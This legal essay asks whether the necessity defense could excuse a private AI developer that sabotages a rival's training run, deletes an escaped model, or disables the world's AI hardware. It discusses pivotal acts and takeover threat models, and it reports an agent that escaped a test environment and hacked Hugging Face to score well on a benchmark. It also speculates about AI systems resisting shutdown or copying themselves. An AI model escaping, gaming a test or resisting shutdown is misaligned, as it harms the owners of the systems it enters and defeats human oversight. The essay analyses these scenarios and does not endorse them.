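# The Necessity Defense and Private Lawbreaking to Prevent an AI Catastrophe

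## The necessity defense, its legal test and the acts at issue

The necessity defense is a rule of criminal law that clears people who broke the law to prevent a greater harm. The standard example is a hiker in a mountain snowstorm who forces the lock of an empty cabin, burns the owner's firewood and eats the owner's food to stay alive. These acts are ordinarily crimes, and the hiker admits to them. The hiker argues that the owner's losses are a smaller evil than the hiker's death, and that the law should not punish a person for choosing the smaller evil. American lawyers therefore also call the defense "choice of evils" or "lesser evils".

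Necessity cases tend to be small. Prisoners plead necessity after escaping, and drunk drivers plead it after taking an injured friend to the hospital. The debate over advanced AI raises the possibility of a much larger case. Some researchers think that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and kill most or all of humanity, and a few have argued that preventing this will require one drastic act by whoever builds such systems first. If a private company committed a crime by taking that step, the company and its directors would have to answer for it in court. Whether necessity could clear them depends on the defense's several requirements, which differ between legal systems.

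### Justification and excuse

Criminal lawyers sort most defenses into justifications and excuses. A defendant who pleads a justification argues that the act was permissible in the circumstances, while one who pleads an excuse concedes that the act was wrong but denies being to blame for it, for example because of insanity. *Necessity as a Justification*, a critique of Canadian necessity law, draws the distinction from the philosopher J. L. Austin's essay "A Plea for Excuses" and from George Fletcher's *Rethinking Criminal Law* (1978).

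The hiker fits the idea of justification well. Most people would say that breaking into the cabin was right, that a companion could properly help with the lock, and that an owner who arrived during the storm would be wrong to throw the hiker out.

The classification also has legal consequences for third parties. Robinson, Kussmaul and colleagues (2015), in *The American Criminal Code*, surveyed the criminal law of the fifty US states, the District of Columbia and the federal government. They found general agreement that a person may use force against an attacker who has only an excuse, but not against one whose force is objectively justified. An attacker who wrongly believes that the force is justified counts as using unlawful force, so the victim may fight back. The rule concerns force against people, but its reasoning also applies to other acts. If necessity is a justification, other people's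 right to resist the defendant could depend on whether the danger was real or the defendant only thought so.

Legal systems classify necessity differently. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) treats it as a justification, under the name "choice of evils". The institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, adopted the code in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. German law treats necessity as a justification in some cases and an excuse in others. Under section 34 of the German Criminal Code, an act of necessity is lawful if it protects an interest that clearly outweighs the one it harms. Section 35 excuses a person who commits an unlawful act to save their own life, limb or liberty, or that of a relative or someone close. The person acts "without guilt", but the act remains unlawful.

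Canada treats necessity as an excuse, a position the Supreme Court of Canada set out in *R. v. Perka, Nelson, Hines and Johnson* (1984). A ship carrying marijuana from Colombia to Alaska developed mechanical trouble in bad weather and made for the Canadian coast, where it ran aground. The captain feared that it would capsize and ordered the crew to unload the cargo. Prosecutors charged the smugglers with importing marijuana into Canada and possessing it for trafficking. The smugglers answered that they had never planned to bring it into the country. Justice Dickson based the defense on the injustice of punishing someone who had no reasonable choice left. In his view, the act is still wrong, but the law excuses it because normal human instincts "remorselessly compelled" it.

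A defense with that rationale has to be narrow. Dickson wrote that courts should confine it to acts that are "normatively 'involuntary'", meaning that the person could physically have done otherwise but nobody could fairly expect them to. A Nova Scotia court decision applies those words to a Mr. Pleau, who had driven while impaired because his companion had fallen and gashed his head. *Necessity as a Justification* objects that a rule that admits only excuses will breed "argument based on fiction and casuistry". The objection has some force, because many people choose the lesser evil calmly and deliberately, and a court that wants to clear them under the Canadian rule has to describe them as though they had no will of their own. An AI company's board that votes for an illegal act after weeks of study would be an extreme example of such a deliberate choice.

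### Neighboring defenses

Self-defense is more familiar than necessity and in some respects more generous, but it justifies acts against a narrower group of people. The Model Penal Code allows force against another person only to protect against that person's own unlawful force "on the present occasion". Necessity has no such limit, so the hiker may use the cabin even though its owner threatened nobody. A company that trains an AI system is not, on any ordinary reading, using unlawful force against anyone, so a developer that wanted to justify stopping it would have to argue necessity.

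Duress covers people who commit crimes because somebody threatened them. Under the Model Penal Code, the threat must be one of unlawful force that "a person of reasonable firmness" could not have resisted. California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3402. Duress or Threats*, describes a threat of immediate danger that comes with an open or implied demand to commit the crime. When the danger is a little less immediate, or when nobody has demanded a crime, as in a storm, California lawyers turn to necessity. The Model Penal Code keeps the two defenses independent, so a defendant who fails on one may still succeed on the other.

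Civil disobedience is open lawbreaking that aims to change a law or policy by persuading the public or the government. Protesters have often pleaded necessity, and courts have mostly rejected the defense, as in *United States v. Schoon*, reasoning that a protest averts harm only indirectly, if at all. The hiker's break-in ends the danger directly, as would the acts that concern AI developers, if they worked.

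A government acting under emergency powers usually does not need the necessity defense, because a statute or court order already authorizes what it does. The Model Penal Code has a separate justification for such conduct, "execution of public duty", and Robinson and colleagues found that at least 51 of the 52 American jurisdictions treat conduct the law requires or authorizes as justified. A private company has no such powers, but the Code extends the justification to people who assist a public officer. It protects them even when the officer exceeded his authority, provided they believed the law authorized their help. Deadly force is an exception, which the law must expressly authorize. A developer that shut down a dangerous system at an official's request would therefore be in a much better legal position than one that did so on its own judgment.

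### The tests

Scholars most often discuss the version of the necessity defense in Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code. It justifies breaking the law when a person believes that doing so is necessary to prevent a harm or evil to themselves or others, subject to three conditions. The evil avoided must be greater than the evil that the broken law exists to prevent, there must be no other provision that deals with the specific situation, and it must not be plain that the legislature meant to exclude the defense.

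The word "believes" in the section applies only to whether the act was necessary. The judge or jury decides which evil was greater, so a defendant's sincere belief that a stand of old trees matters more than a human life does not help him. A defendant who was reckless or negligent in bringing about the emergency, or in judging that the act was necessary, loses the defense against any charge for which recklessness or negligence is enough. The Institute's explanatory notes give the example of a man who kills on purpose because he negligently believes he must do so to save his own life. The Code treats him as a negligent killer rather than a purposeful one. By the same logic, a developer that carelessly misjudged a danger would keep the defense against a charge that requires purpose or knowledge, such as deliberate damage to property, but lose it against a charge of negligent homicide.

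The Model Penal Code's necessity section does not mention imminence, the requirement that the danger be about to occur. This omission matters for AI because the feared event may be months or years away. *Pennsylvania Crimes Code* section 503 follows the Model Penal Code almost word for word, but many legislatures have not copied the omission. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Choice of evils* adds the word "imminent" to the Code's language, so the actor must believe the conduct necessary "to avoid an imminent harm or evil".

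Robinson and colleagues found that at least 45 of the 52 US jurisdictions recognize some form of the necessity defense. Twenty-eight require an imminent harm. Seventeen state expressly that a readily available and less harmful alternative defeats the claim, though Robinson and colleagues note that the word "necessary" already implies this. A majority refuse the defense where the legislature has already ranked the competing harms. Twenty-seven refuse it to people who caused the emergency, but they differ on how much fault bars the defense. Twelve require the defendant to be "without fault", six follow the Model Penal Code's sliding scale, six require recklessness to bar it, and California, Indiana and Nevada ask whether the defendant substantially contributed to the emergency. Georgia's statute extends justification to any case that stands on "the same footing of reason and justice" as its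 listed ones, while Arizona's rules the defense out for homicide and serious physical injury. Florida's courts also require the defendant to stop breaking the law as soon as the necessity ends.

These numbers can be reconciled with Hoffheimer's finding, in *Codifying Necessity*, that Congress and most state legislatures have refused to enact any general necessity defense and that the Model Penal Code's version is "bad law almost everywhere". Robinson and colleagues filled gaps in the statutes with judicial decisions, and in many places the defense exists only because judges recognize it. Hoffheimer's finding is still a useful warning to defendants who would rely on section 3.02 as printed, because most American jurisdictions never enacted that text.

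Federal law is the clearest case. A national commission that drafted a federal criminal code in 1971 left choice of evils out, on the view that even the best wording would be "a potential source of unwarranted difficulty in ordinary cases". Federal courts have applied the defense anyway, and Schwartz (2008), in *A Common Law Necessity Defense in Federal Criminal Law?*, takes up whether they have the authority to do so. The usual formula has four parts, which Schwartz traces through *Schoon* to the earlier case of *United States v. Aguilar*. The Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)* puts them in a form that judges can read to juries. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and other western states, and so for several of the leading AI companies. Its instruction requires that

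- the defendant faced a choice of evils and chose the lesser one;
- the defendant reasonably acted to prevent imminent harm;
- the defendant reasonably anticipated that the conduct would prevent that harm;
- there were no other reasonable legal alternatives to breaking the law.

The instruction has the word "excuse" in its title, but it requires jurors to compare evils, which is characteristic of a justification. According to the court's commentary, the defense was traditionally for people forced to choose between evils by physical forces, such as a storm, and defendants usually invoke it when they acted for the general welfare. The standard is objective. The court made clear in *United States v. Powers* (2025) that reasonableness governs the last three parts of the test, so an honest but unreasonable fear of catastrophe would not be enough.

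California's courts use a different list. The Judicial Council of California's jury instruction *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025) requires the defendant to prove that he acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to himself or someone else; that he had no adequate legal alternative; that his acts did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided; that he actually believed the act was necessary; that a reasonable person would have believed it too; and that he did not substantially contribute to the emergency. The last element is not in the Ninth Circuit's list, and a developer whose own product caused the danger would still have to prove it. But the word "evil" is broad. A California appeals court held that a homeless man charged with sleeping in a park could present the defense to a jury, because lack of sleep is arguably a significant evil and he could not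 afford a lawful place to lie down.

Section 34 of the German Criminal Code covers acts to avert a "present danger" to life, limb, liberty, honor, property or any other legal interest. There must be no other way to avert the danger, and the act must be an "adequate means" of doing so. The interest the act protects must also "substantially" outweigh the one it damages. Section 34 does not mention the defendant's own responsibility for the danger, but under Section 35, which covers necessity as an excuse, a court can expect a person who caused the danger to put up with it.

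English and Canadian law are more cautious. Canadian courts excuse an act as involuntary only if the peril was imminent, there was no reasonable legal alternative, and the harm done was proportionate to the harm avoided. English courts were long reluctant to accept a general defense of necessity, largely because of *Dudley and Stephens* (1884), in which two shipwrecked sailors were convicted of murder for killing a cabin boy for food. In *Re A (Children)* (2000), which concerned surgery to separate conjoined twins, Lord Justice Brooke accepted the defense on three conditions drawn from the Victorian jurist James Fitzjames Stephen. *Necessity and Death* compares the two systems and prefers the Canadian approach, which excludes intentional killing from the defense.

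| Test | Danger | Alternatives | Balance of harms | Belief and fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code § 3.02 | Any harm or evil; imminence not mentioned | Act necessary | Evil avoided greater than the evil the offense targets | Actual belief; recklessness or negligence narrows the defense |
| US federal (Ninth Circuit) | Imminent harm | No reasonable legal alternative | Lesser evil chosen | Reasonable expectation that the act will prevent the harm |
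| California (CALCRIM 3403) | Emergency; significant bodily harm or evil | No adequate legal alternative | No greater danger created than avoided | Actual and reasonable belief; no substantial contribution to the emergency |
| Germany (§ 34) | Present danger to any legal interest | No other way to avert the danger | Protected interest substantially outweighs the other | Act an adequate means; prior fault not mentioned |
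| Canada (*Perka*) | Imminent peril | No reasonable legal alternative | Harm done in proportion to harm avoided | Act normatively involuntary |
| England (*Re A*) | Inevitable and irreparable evil | No more than reasonably necessary | Evil inflicted not disproportionate | Not part of Stephen's three conditions |

### Who has to prove what, and to whom

Necessity is an affirmative defense. The defendant raises it, and it can lead to an acquittal even if the prosecution has proved every element of the crime. The notes to the California instruction describe it as a policy decision not to punish the defendant despite proof of the crime.

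Jurisdictions differ on who bears the burden of proof. Under the Model Penal Code, once there is some evidence of necessity, the prosecution must disprove it beyond a reasonable doubt. In California and the Ninth Circuit, the defendant must prove each element by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. The difference is large for claims about a future catastrophe. A developer who could show only a 30 percent chance that no lawful alternative existed might well raise a reasonable doubt, which would be enough under the Model Penal Code, but the same showing would fail in California and the Ninth Circuit.

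Many necessity claims never reach the jury, because the judge first decides whether the jury may consider the defense. In the Ninth Circuit, a defendant may present necessity to the jury only if his evidence, read in the way most favorable to him, would establish every element. California judges require "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that, if believed, would allow a reasonable jury to find the defense more likely than not. In *People v. Miceli*, a California case summarized by Lexplug, the trial judge refused to instruct the jury on necessity, and Miceli received five years of probation, including a year in county jail. The appeals court upheld the refusal because Miceli had an adequate legal alternative and had not shown that complaining to the police would have been futile.

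The defense therefore fails if evidence for any one element is missing, however strong the evidence on the others. Suppose the hiker passed a staffed ranger station on the way to the cabin. Even if meteorologists testified that the storm was deadly, the judge would keep the defense from the jury, because their testimony doesn't show that the hiker had no lawful way to survive. For an AI developer, the equivalent witnesses would be experts on the risk of catastrophe. Their testimony, like most public argument about AI risk, would bear mainly on the size of the danger and perhaps its timing. A judge could assume that all of it was true and still rule the defense out because the developer had never called a regulator or applied for an injunction.

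Under the Model Penal Code, a justification in criminal law leaves civil remedies intact, so the cabin owner may still be able to sue for the price of the lock after an acquittal.

### Pivotal acts

The idea that someone might have to take drastic action to prevent an AI catastrophe is closely associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone. He calls such an action a "pivotal act". *Pivotal act*, his entry on Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what their builders intend), applies the term to actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". "Pivotal" once covered disasters as well, but by late 2021 researchers used it only for good events that secure a win for humanity or drastically raise the chance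 of one.

Arbital calls this a "guarded" definition, meaning that it is deliberately narrow to keep people from stretching it to cover whatever they already wanted to do. The entry illustrates the threshold with a deck of cards in which aces represent superintelligent systems, with red aces good and black ones disastrous. A card that changed the share of red aces from 10 percent to 90 percent would be pivotal. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 percent to 51 would be very welcome but would not count. Curing cancer would not count either, since AI development would continue as before. The listed candidates include making people far more intelligent, running human minds at high speed on computers, and preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences with "only acceptable amounts of collateral damage". The definition does not require a pivotal act to be illegal, and making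 people more intelligent might break no law. The attempt to guard the term has had limited success. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a later post, remarks that most people seem to have picked up the term from context without ever reading the definition.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that somebody must perform such an act. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities at or beyond the human level. Yudkowsky reasons that the necessary chips are everywhere and knowledge of the methods keeps spreading, so five other groups will be able to destroy the world about two years after the leading group can. If the leader builds only a weak and harmless system, or builds nothing, one of the others will eventually build a dangerous one. He concludes that one group has to use its AI for something large enough to stop the rest while there are still few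 of them. He sees no act that is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to work.

His usual example is "burn all GPUs", which means destroying the world's graphics processors, the chips on which AI systems run. People often cite this as a plan, but he says nobody would want to use a powerful AGI this way, because hunting down every such chip in the open world would be needlessly difficult to do safely. He describes the example as a mild overestimate of how powerful the real act would have to be. He uses an example he can disown because every pivotal act he knows of is too far outside respectable opinion to discuss in public, and he expects that to remain so. He still holds that someone must do something of nearly that magnitude.

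Yudkowsky also writes in the essay that he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing over a billion people. He thinks the alternative is the near-certain death of everyone, so on his premises this is an ordinary choice of evils. A court would first ask the defendant to prove those premises.

### Three cases

Three hypothetical cases test the requirements one at a time. In each, the developer is a private company that builds the most capable AI systems. It acts without any government's authorization and sincerely believes its act will prevent a catastrophe. Under the Model Penal Code, the company itself can be guilty of a crime if its board or a senior manager authorized, ordered or recklessly tolerated the crime. The executives who ordered it and the engineers who knowingly helped can also be guilty.

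In the rival-run case, a developer comes to believe that a competitor's training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model, will produce a system nobody can control, and illegally disables the run. Nobody is hurt, but the competitor loses its work and whatever it spent on the run. The likely charges are unauthorized access to computers, damage to computers or data, and ordinary criminal damage if any equipment is harmed. In the United States, many of these would be federal charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute on computer intrusion, so the federal test, whose source is in doubt, would apply. The competitor may have broken no law, but unlike the cabin owner, it is the source of the supposed danger.

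In the escaped-model case, a copy of one of the developer's models has escaped and is running on strangers' computers. The developer enters those computers without permission and deletes the copy. The offenses are again unauthorized access and interference with data, potentially with one count for every machine. The harm to each owner may be slight, and some owners might be glad to have the program gone. These owners closely resemble the cabin owner, since they did nothing to create the danger and the developer uses their property to end it. Unlike the hiker, however, the developer may have helped create the danger.

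Only the worldwide-halt case clearly meets Arbital's definition of a pivotal act, because stopping one run or deleting one copy leaves every other developer free to continue. In this case, a developer disables most of the world's AI hardware. It foresees that some bystanders will die when services that depend on the hardware fail, though it does not want anyone to die and cannot know who will. The charges would include homicide as well as damage to property and computers. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who is practically certain that an act will cause death kills knowingly, which is murder even if causing death was not the purpose. A person who consciously takes a substantial and unjustifiable risk of causing death is reckless, which is manslaughter, or murder if the recklessness shows extreme indifference to human life. Because the hardware and the dead would be spread over many countries,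 prosecutors in each could bring charges under their own criminal law, which might have a different version of the necessity defense or none.

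## How near the danger must be

In the standard necessity case, the danger and the crime are minutes or hours apart, as when a hiker breaks into a cabin to escape a snowstorm. An AI developer who broke the law to prevent a catastrophe would be trying to stop something that might be months or years away and has never happened before. A court that requires imminence could reject the defense because of that delay alone, even if it thought the developer's fears were sound.

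"Imminent" and "immediate" differ slightly in meaning, although courts often use them interchangeably. In *Regina v Mustafa Shakir Abdul-Hussain* (1998), a hijacking case in the English Court of Appeal, a defense lawyer defined an imminent danger as one that hangs over a person's head and will come shortly, and an immediate danger as the next thing to happen. A prisoner due to hang at dawn is in imminent danger at midnight, but not in immediate danger until the guards come to the cell.

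### Why timing matters

A death next year is as bad as a death tonight. The main explanation for why a court should still care about the date is that nearness is evidence of other things that are harder to prove.

Once the snow is falling, the hiker can see that the storm is real, whereas a storm predicted for next week may miss the mountain. A week's notice would also give the hiker time to walk down to the valley, so the lack of time helps show that only the break-in would have worked. Finally, more time would let the authorities help. People generally have to leave force and the seizure of property to the police and the courts, and the case for an exception is strongest when no official could arrive in time to prevent the harm. Braun (2024), in *Women Who Kill Their Abusive Intimate Partners in Non-Confrontational Circumstances*, gives a similar reason for the German rule that likely future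 attacks do not trigger the right of self-defense: a wider right could undercut the duty to seek official help first.

Where necessity is an excuse, the nearness of the danger is part of what excuses the act, as well as evidence that the act was needed. English courts require that the danger overbear the defendant's will, and a danger two years away seldom does that.

### Strict rules

New York has some of the strictest wording in the United States. Section 35.05 of its Penal Law covers an "emergency measure" to avoid an injury that is both "imminent" and "about to occur". The federal test also requires imminent harm. Under either rule, proving that a catastrophe was certain to happen in two years would not prove that it was imminent.

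A strict imminence requirement can defeat the defense even when the danger is deadly and well documented, as in *Commonwealth v. Leno* (1993), decided by the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts. Harry Leno and Robert Ingalls ran a needle exchange in the city of Lynn, where they swapped 150 to 200 clean needles for used ones each week to slow the spread of AIDS. Massachusetts prohibited distributing needles without a prescription. At trial, an official from New Haven, Connecticut, testified that about 60 percent of the needles people turned in when that city's exchange began carried HIV, and that the program had cut new infections among participants by an estimated 33 percent. The trial judge refused to instruct the jury on necessity, and the high court upheld the convictions.

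The court required a danger that was "clear and imminent" and not "debatable or speculative", and it classed the spread of AIDS as a long-term hazard. It held that preventing possible future harm does not excuse systematic lawbreaking in the hope of an eventual benefit to the public. This reasoning is open to question, because some of the infections Leno prevented may have been only hours away. Somebody might otherwise have shared a contaminated needle on the same night that he took it in. The court judged the danger by the program's effect on the epidemic as a whole, and only that effect was distant. It also inferred from the differences between states' prescription laws that the right response was still a matter of debate. Yet Chief Justice Liacos, who agreed with the result, called the expert evidence for needle exchanges "overwhelming and uncontroverted".

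An AI developer would have particular trouble with the court's statement that imminence does not involve a comparison of harms. Under that rule, the size of a catastrophe cannot make up for its distance in time, so human extinction in three years is no more imminent than a flood in three years. The word "debatable" is also an obstacle, because experts dispute most claims about AI risk.

Events after the arrests give some support to the strict rule. The Massachusetts legislature authorized a pilot needle exchange program in 1993, as the state's Supreme Judicial Court recounted in *Commonwealth v. Landry* (2002). A Cambridge police policy dates the change to July 1, two weeks before the *Leno* decision. The danger was slow enough for the legislature to respond, but two years had passed since the arrests, and the new law came too late to protect anyone infected in the meantime.

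### Looser rules

The Model Penal Code does not require the harm to be imminent. A distant harm makes it harder to accept the defendant's belief that the act was necessary, but it does not rule out the defense.

English law reached a middle position in the hijacking case. The defendants were Shiite Muslims from southern Iraq who had fled Saddam Hussein's government and overstayed in Sudan. They feared being deported to Iraq, tortured and probably killed, and one was already under a death sentence. In August 1996 they used knives and fake grenades to seize a Sudanese airliner bound for Jordan, which landed at Stansted, near London. They pleaded duress of circumstances, the English name for necessity as an excuse. The trial judge kept the defense from the jury because he thought the crime had to be "virtually a spontaneous reaction" to the danger. He counted five events that would have to occur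 before anyone died: detection, a decision to arrest, a decision to deport, the deportation itself, and the execution.

The Court of Appeal quashed the six men's hijacking convictions. The judges held that the peril had to be imminent and had to be weighing on the defendants' minds when they acted, but the killing did not have to be about to happen. The length of the delay was relevant but not decisive. The judges said that if Anne Frank had stolen a car to flee Amsterdam, English law would not have required her to wait for "the Gestapo's knock on the door" before she could plead the defense. They relied on *Hudson and Taylor* (1971), in which two young women lied in court after threats of violence. Nobody was going to attack them in the witness box, but the threat was already influencing them when they testified.

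The House of Lords later moved back toward the strict view. In *R v Hasan* (2005), a case about duress by threats, Lord Bingham criticized *Hudson and Taylor* for weakening the rule that the defendant must expect the violence almost at once. A defendant in England today therefore could not count on the more generous approach.

German law has a more settled way of dealing with dangers whose timing is unknown. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2003) explained it in the "house tyrant" case. A woman had suffered about fifteen years of worsening violence from her husband, who had recently begun hitting their daughters too. In September 2001, hours after another beating, she shot him while he slept. The trial court convicted her of murder and sentenced her to nine years in prison.

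Both German necessity provisions require a "present" danger. According to the BGH, a danger is present when harm is so likely that protective measures must begin at once to be sure of preventing it. A lasting danger (*Dauergefahr*), which could turn into harm at any time, can meet this test even if the harm may not come for a while. The sleeping husband posed such a danger, since he had attacked his wife straight out of sleep before and would probably resume the quarrel when he woke. The court ruled out a justification under section 34 because German law does not weigh one life against another. But it ordered a new trial because the lower court had not considered whether section 35 excused her.

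The looser rule on timing helped the wife meet one requirement, but her defense failed on another, whether she could have averted the danger some other way. The BGH expected a person in her position to turn to the state for help first. On retrial, Braun reports, the court found that she could have left with her children and sentenced her to four and a half years. Braun objects that the BGH assumed, without citing evidence, that women who ask the German authorities for protection will get it.

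### The last-chance argument

Under the German definition, the date of the harm matters much less than the date by which someone must act. The hijackers' lawyers similarly objected that the trial judge's rule would withhold the defense until the firing squad raised its rifles.

The argument assumes that imminence matters only as a sign of necessity. A person who waits until a danger is close usually loses nothing and may find a lawful way out. But suppose the hiker is diabetic and has two days' insulin left, a rescue party needs two days to arrive, and the only radio is in the locked cabin. The hiker's death is not imminent, but if the hiker waits until it is, the call for help will come too late. The break-in is necessary now, and a strict imminence rule would forbid it at the only time it could work. On this view, a court should ask whether the defendant had reached the last chance to prevent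 the harm. The Model Penal Code's rule on self-defense is similar, since it requires force to be "immediately necessary" but does not require the attack to be immediate.

The argument fits the more extreme predictions about AI. If a dangerous system could resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere as soon as it was running, the last chance to stop it would come before it had hurt anyone. By the time the harm was imminent, the system might be impossible to stop, and the defense would then cover only acts that were too late to work.

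The usual reply is that the last-chance test would let anyone with a long-range forecast claim the defense. The hiker's deadline depends on facts that other people can check, such as how long rescuers take to climb the mountain. An AI developer's deadline might depend on the same disputed theory that predicts the catastrophe. A person who accepts that theory could then nearly always describe the present as the last chance. If two rival developers held such theories about each other, the test would entitle each to sabotage the other. The judges in *Hudson and Taylor* allowed some delay between threat and harm, but still warned that nobody may commit a crime "merely to secure his own peace of mind".

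The reply works well against a deadline that only the defendant can see, but not against the insulin case. A court could accept the last-chance test and still require independent evidence of the deadline. German law comes fairly close to this position, because its courts judge whether a danger was present objectively, from the standpoint of the time the defendant acted.

### The three cases

The escaped-model case fits the imminence requirement best because the system exists, is outside its developer's control, and may be spreading to more machines while the developer deliberates. This is close to the German idea of a lasting danger, since the harm could come at any time. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a real escape of this general kind, in which an agent running on OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging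 Face, an online hub for AI models and data, to get a high score on a cybersecurity test. But an escape alone would not prove that a catastrophe is near. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Stokel-Walker that the agent had not gone rogue and had simply cheated at its task.

Under a strict rule, then, the developer would need evidence of what the escaped copy was doing or was about to do. It might do better to plead a smaller harm, such as the copy's unauthorized use of strangers' computers. That intrusion is already harming the owners, and deleting the copy may do them very little harm. The developer would not have to predict a catastrophe to show that the intrusion was happening. But it would have to stop accessing the computers as soon as the copy was gone, because the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts and some other courts require the necessity to last as long as the lawbreaking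 does.

In the rival-run case, the system that the developer fears does not exist yet. Before anyone is harmed, the run has to finish and produce a system as capable as the developer predicts, the system has to be uncontrollable, the competitor's tests and safeguards have to miss the problem, and the system has to cause a catastrophe. A court that applied the strict rule would probably reject the defense because so many steps remain, much as the hijackers' trial judge did. The Court of Appeal did not think a similar chain of events ruled out the hijackers' defense, but those events were of a familiar kind, since Iraq's government had already executed people like the defendants. No AI training run has ever ended in a catastrophe, so every step after the first is a prediction without a precedent.

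The last-chance test helps the developer only if the catastrophe could no longer be prevented once training ended. That would be plausible if the finished system could escape or deceive its makers before they had properly tested it. If the competitor planned months of testing in a secure facility, the developer would still have time to warn the competitor or go to the authorities, and sabotage during training would be premature. If an unfinished version of the model had already tried to copy itself out of the competitor's computers, the developer would no longer be relying on prediction alone, and this case would begin to resemble the escaped-model case.

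The worldwide-halt case is the hardest to reconcile with a strict rule. The danger is the general prospect that somebody will eventually build something uncontrollable, not a threat from a particular system or company, and a court would probably put it in the same class as the AIDS epidemic in *Leno*. On the last-chance test, the developer could point to the lead of about two years that Yudkowsky expects the first group to have over the others. But only the end of that period would be the last chance to act. A developer that acted at the beginning would have to explain what it would have lost by spending some of that time persuading governments, and one that waited until the end would have had two years to persuade them.

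### Forecasts as evidence

A developer on trial would presumably call expert witnesses to testify that the danger was close. In late 2026 it could find well-informed people to say so, and the prosecution could find others who disagree.

One example is Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a widely followed podcast, wrote in November that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI systems to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks they could plausibly do so as early as 2027. He gives great weight to how quickly AI has solved hard math problems. He also cites the evaluation group METR, which concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before, and that the company's own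 use of AI likely caused most of the acceleration.

Two weeks later, Patel hosted Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they disagree over whether an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them, will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20 percent, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent and expected superintelligence in 2027. Both thought the gap between them was fairly small, and that even a 20 percent chance justified a serious plan. They may be right about planning, but the gap matters to a court, because a danger expected in 2027 may be imminent, while one expected in 2040 leaves time for several elections.

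The most alarming estimate came from Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute who recently joined OpenAI's board. In an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down. He put the risk that AI systems would take over or disempower humanity within a year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. Even this forecast would not easily satisfy a court that requires imminent harm, because a takeover within the year would still be unlikely. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a response to the interview, Häggström (2026) wrote that "the possibility of an imminent intelligence explosion" was worth taking very seriously. A strict court would notice that this is only a possibility, so a developer would have to persuade it that a substantial chance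 of catastrophe is itself a present danger, as a gas leak is dangerous before anyone lights a match.

The effect of the disagreement would depend on the court. Under the *Leno* test it could defeat the defense, because a danger is debatable almost by definition when leading researchers differ by more than a decade on its timing. In the Ninth Circuit, judges read the defendant's evidence favorably before trial, so Erdil's testimony for the prosecution would not by itself keep the defense from the jury, though it might well persuade the jurors later.

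The disagreement causes a different problem for the last-chance test. If Kokotajlo is right, the last chance to act may be very close, while Erdil's median date would leave more than a decade for laws and treaties. A developer unsure which of them to believe might act early to avoid being too late. But it could have reasoned the same way last year, and could do so again next year if the forecasts stay this far apart. Forecasts can also change quickly, as Patel's did when it shifted by several years in about three months. None of these forecasts concerns a particular model or training run. A log showing a model copying itself onto outside computers would be better evidence of imminence than any of them.

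## Lawful alternatives and whether the act would work

Besides proving that a catastrophe was imminent, a developer would have to show that it had no reasonable lawful way to prevent the catastrophe and that it had good reason to expect its crime to work. A hiker who broke into a cabin to escape a storm after passing a staffed ranger station would probably lose the defense, because she had a lawful way to survive. She would probably also lose it if the cabin had no roof, because breaking in would not have protected her from the storm.

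### The Supreme Court's rule on alternatives

The main American rule on alternatives comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Bailey* (1980). In August 1976, four federal prisoners escaped from the District of Columbia jail. The authorities caught them between one and three and a half months later. The prisoners pleaded duress or necessity. Some offered evidence that guards had beaten them, threatened to kill them, and left fires to burn out while smoke collected in the cellblock.

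Justice Rehnquist wrote that the defenses of duress and necessity fail, however a court defines them, if the defendant had a reasonable legal alternative, meaning a chance to refuse to commit the crime and still avoid the threatened harm. A lawful option that would not avoid the harm therefore doesn't count as an alternative. Rehnquist accepted that a prisoner might flee a burning jail, quoting an 1869 decision that "he is not to be hanged because he would not stay to be burnt."

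The Court did not decide whether conditions in the jail justified the escape. The prisoners lost because they made no genuine effort to surrender once they were out of danger. One testified that he called the FBI three times, but he stayed free for about two months after the last call. As in Massachusetts and Florida, the defense applied only while the necessity lasted. A developer that had stopped a competitor's training run might then have time to call the authorities, and a court could excuse the first intrusion but convict the company for any later ones.

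*Bailey* also gives judges a reason to look at alternatives early in a trial. The jury in the main trial heard five days of testimony about jail conditions, which the judge then told them to ignore. Rehnquist suggested that trial judges hear the evidence on surrender first because it takes less time. A judge could likewise find out in an afternoon whether a developer had ever called a regulator, before hearing experts on AI risk who might testify for weeks.

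### Protest and direct action

The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Schoon* (1991) is the leading federal decision on protesters who plead necessity. In December 1989, thirty people entered an Internal Revenue Service office in Tucson to protest US involvement in El Salvador. They chanted, splashed fake blood on the counters, walls and carpet, and ignored a federal officer's orders to leave. Gregory Schoon and two others argued they had acted to prevent further bloodshed in El Salvador. The trial judge accepted that their motives were purely humanitarian but ruled out the defense, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that ruling.

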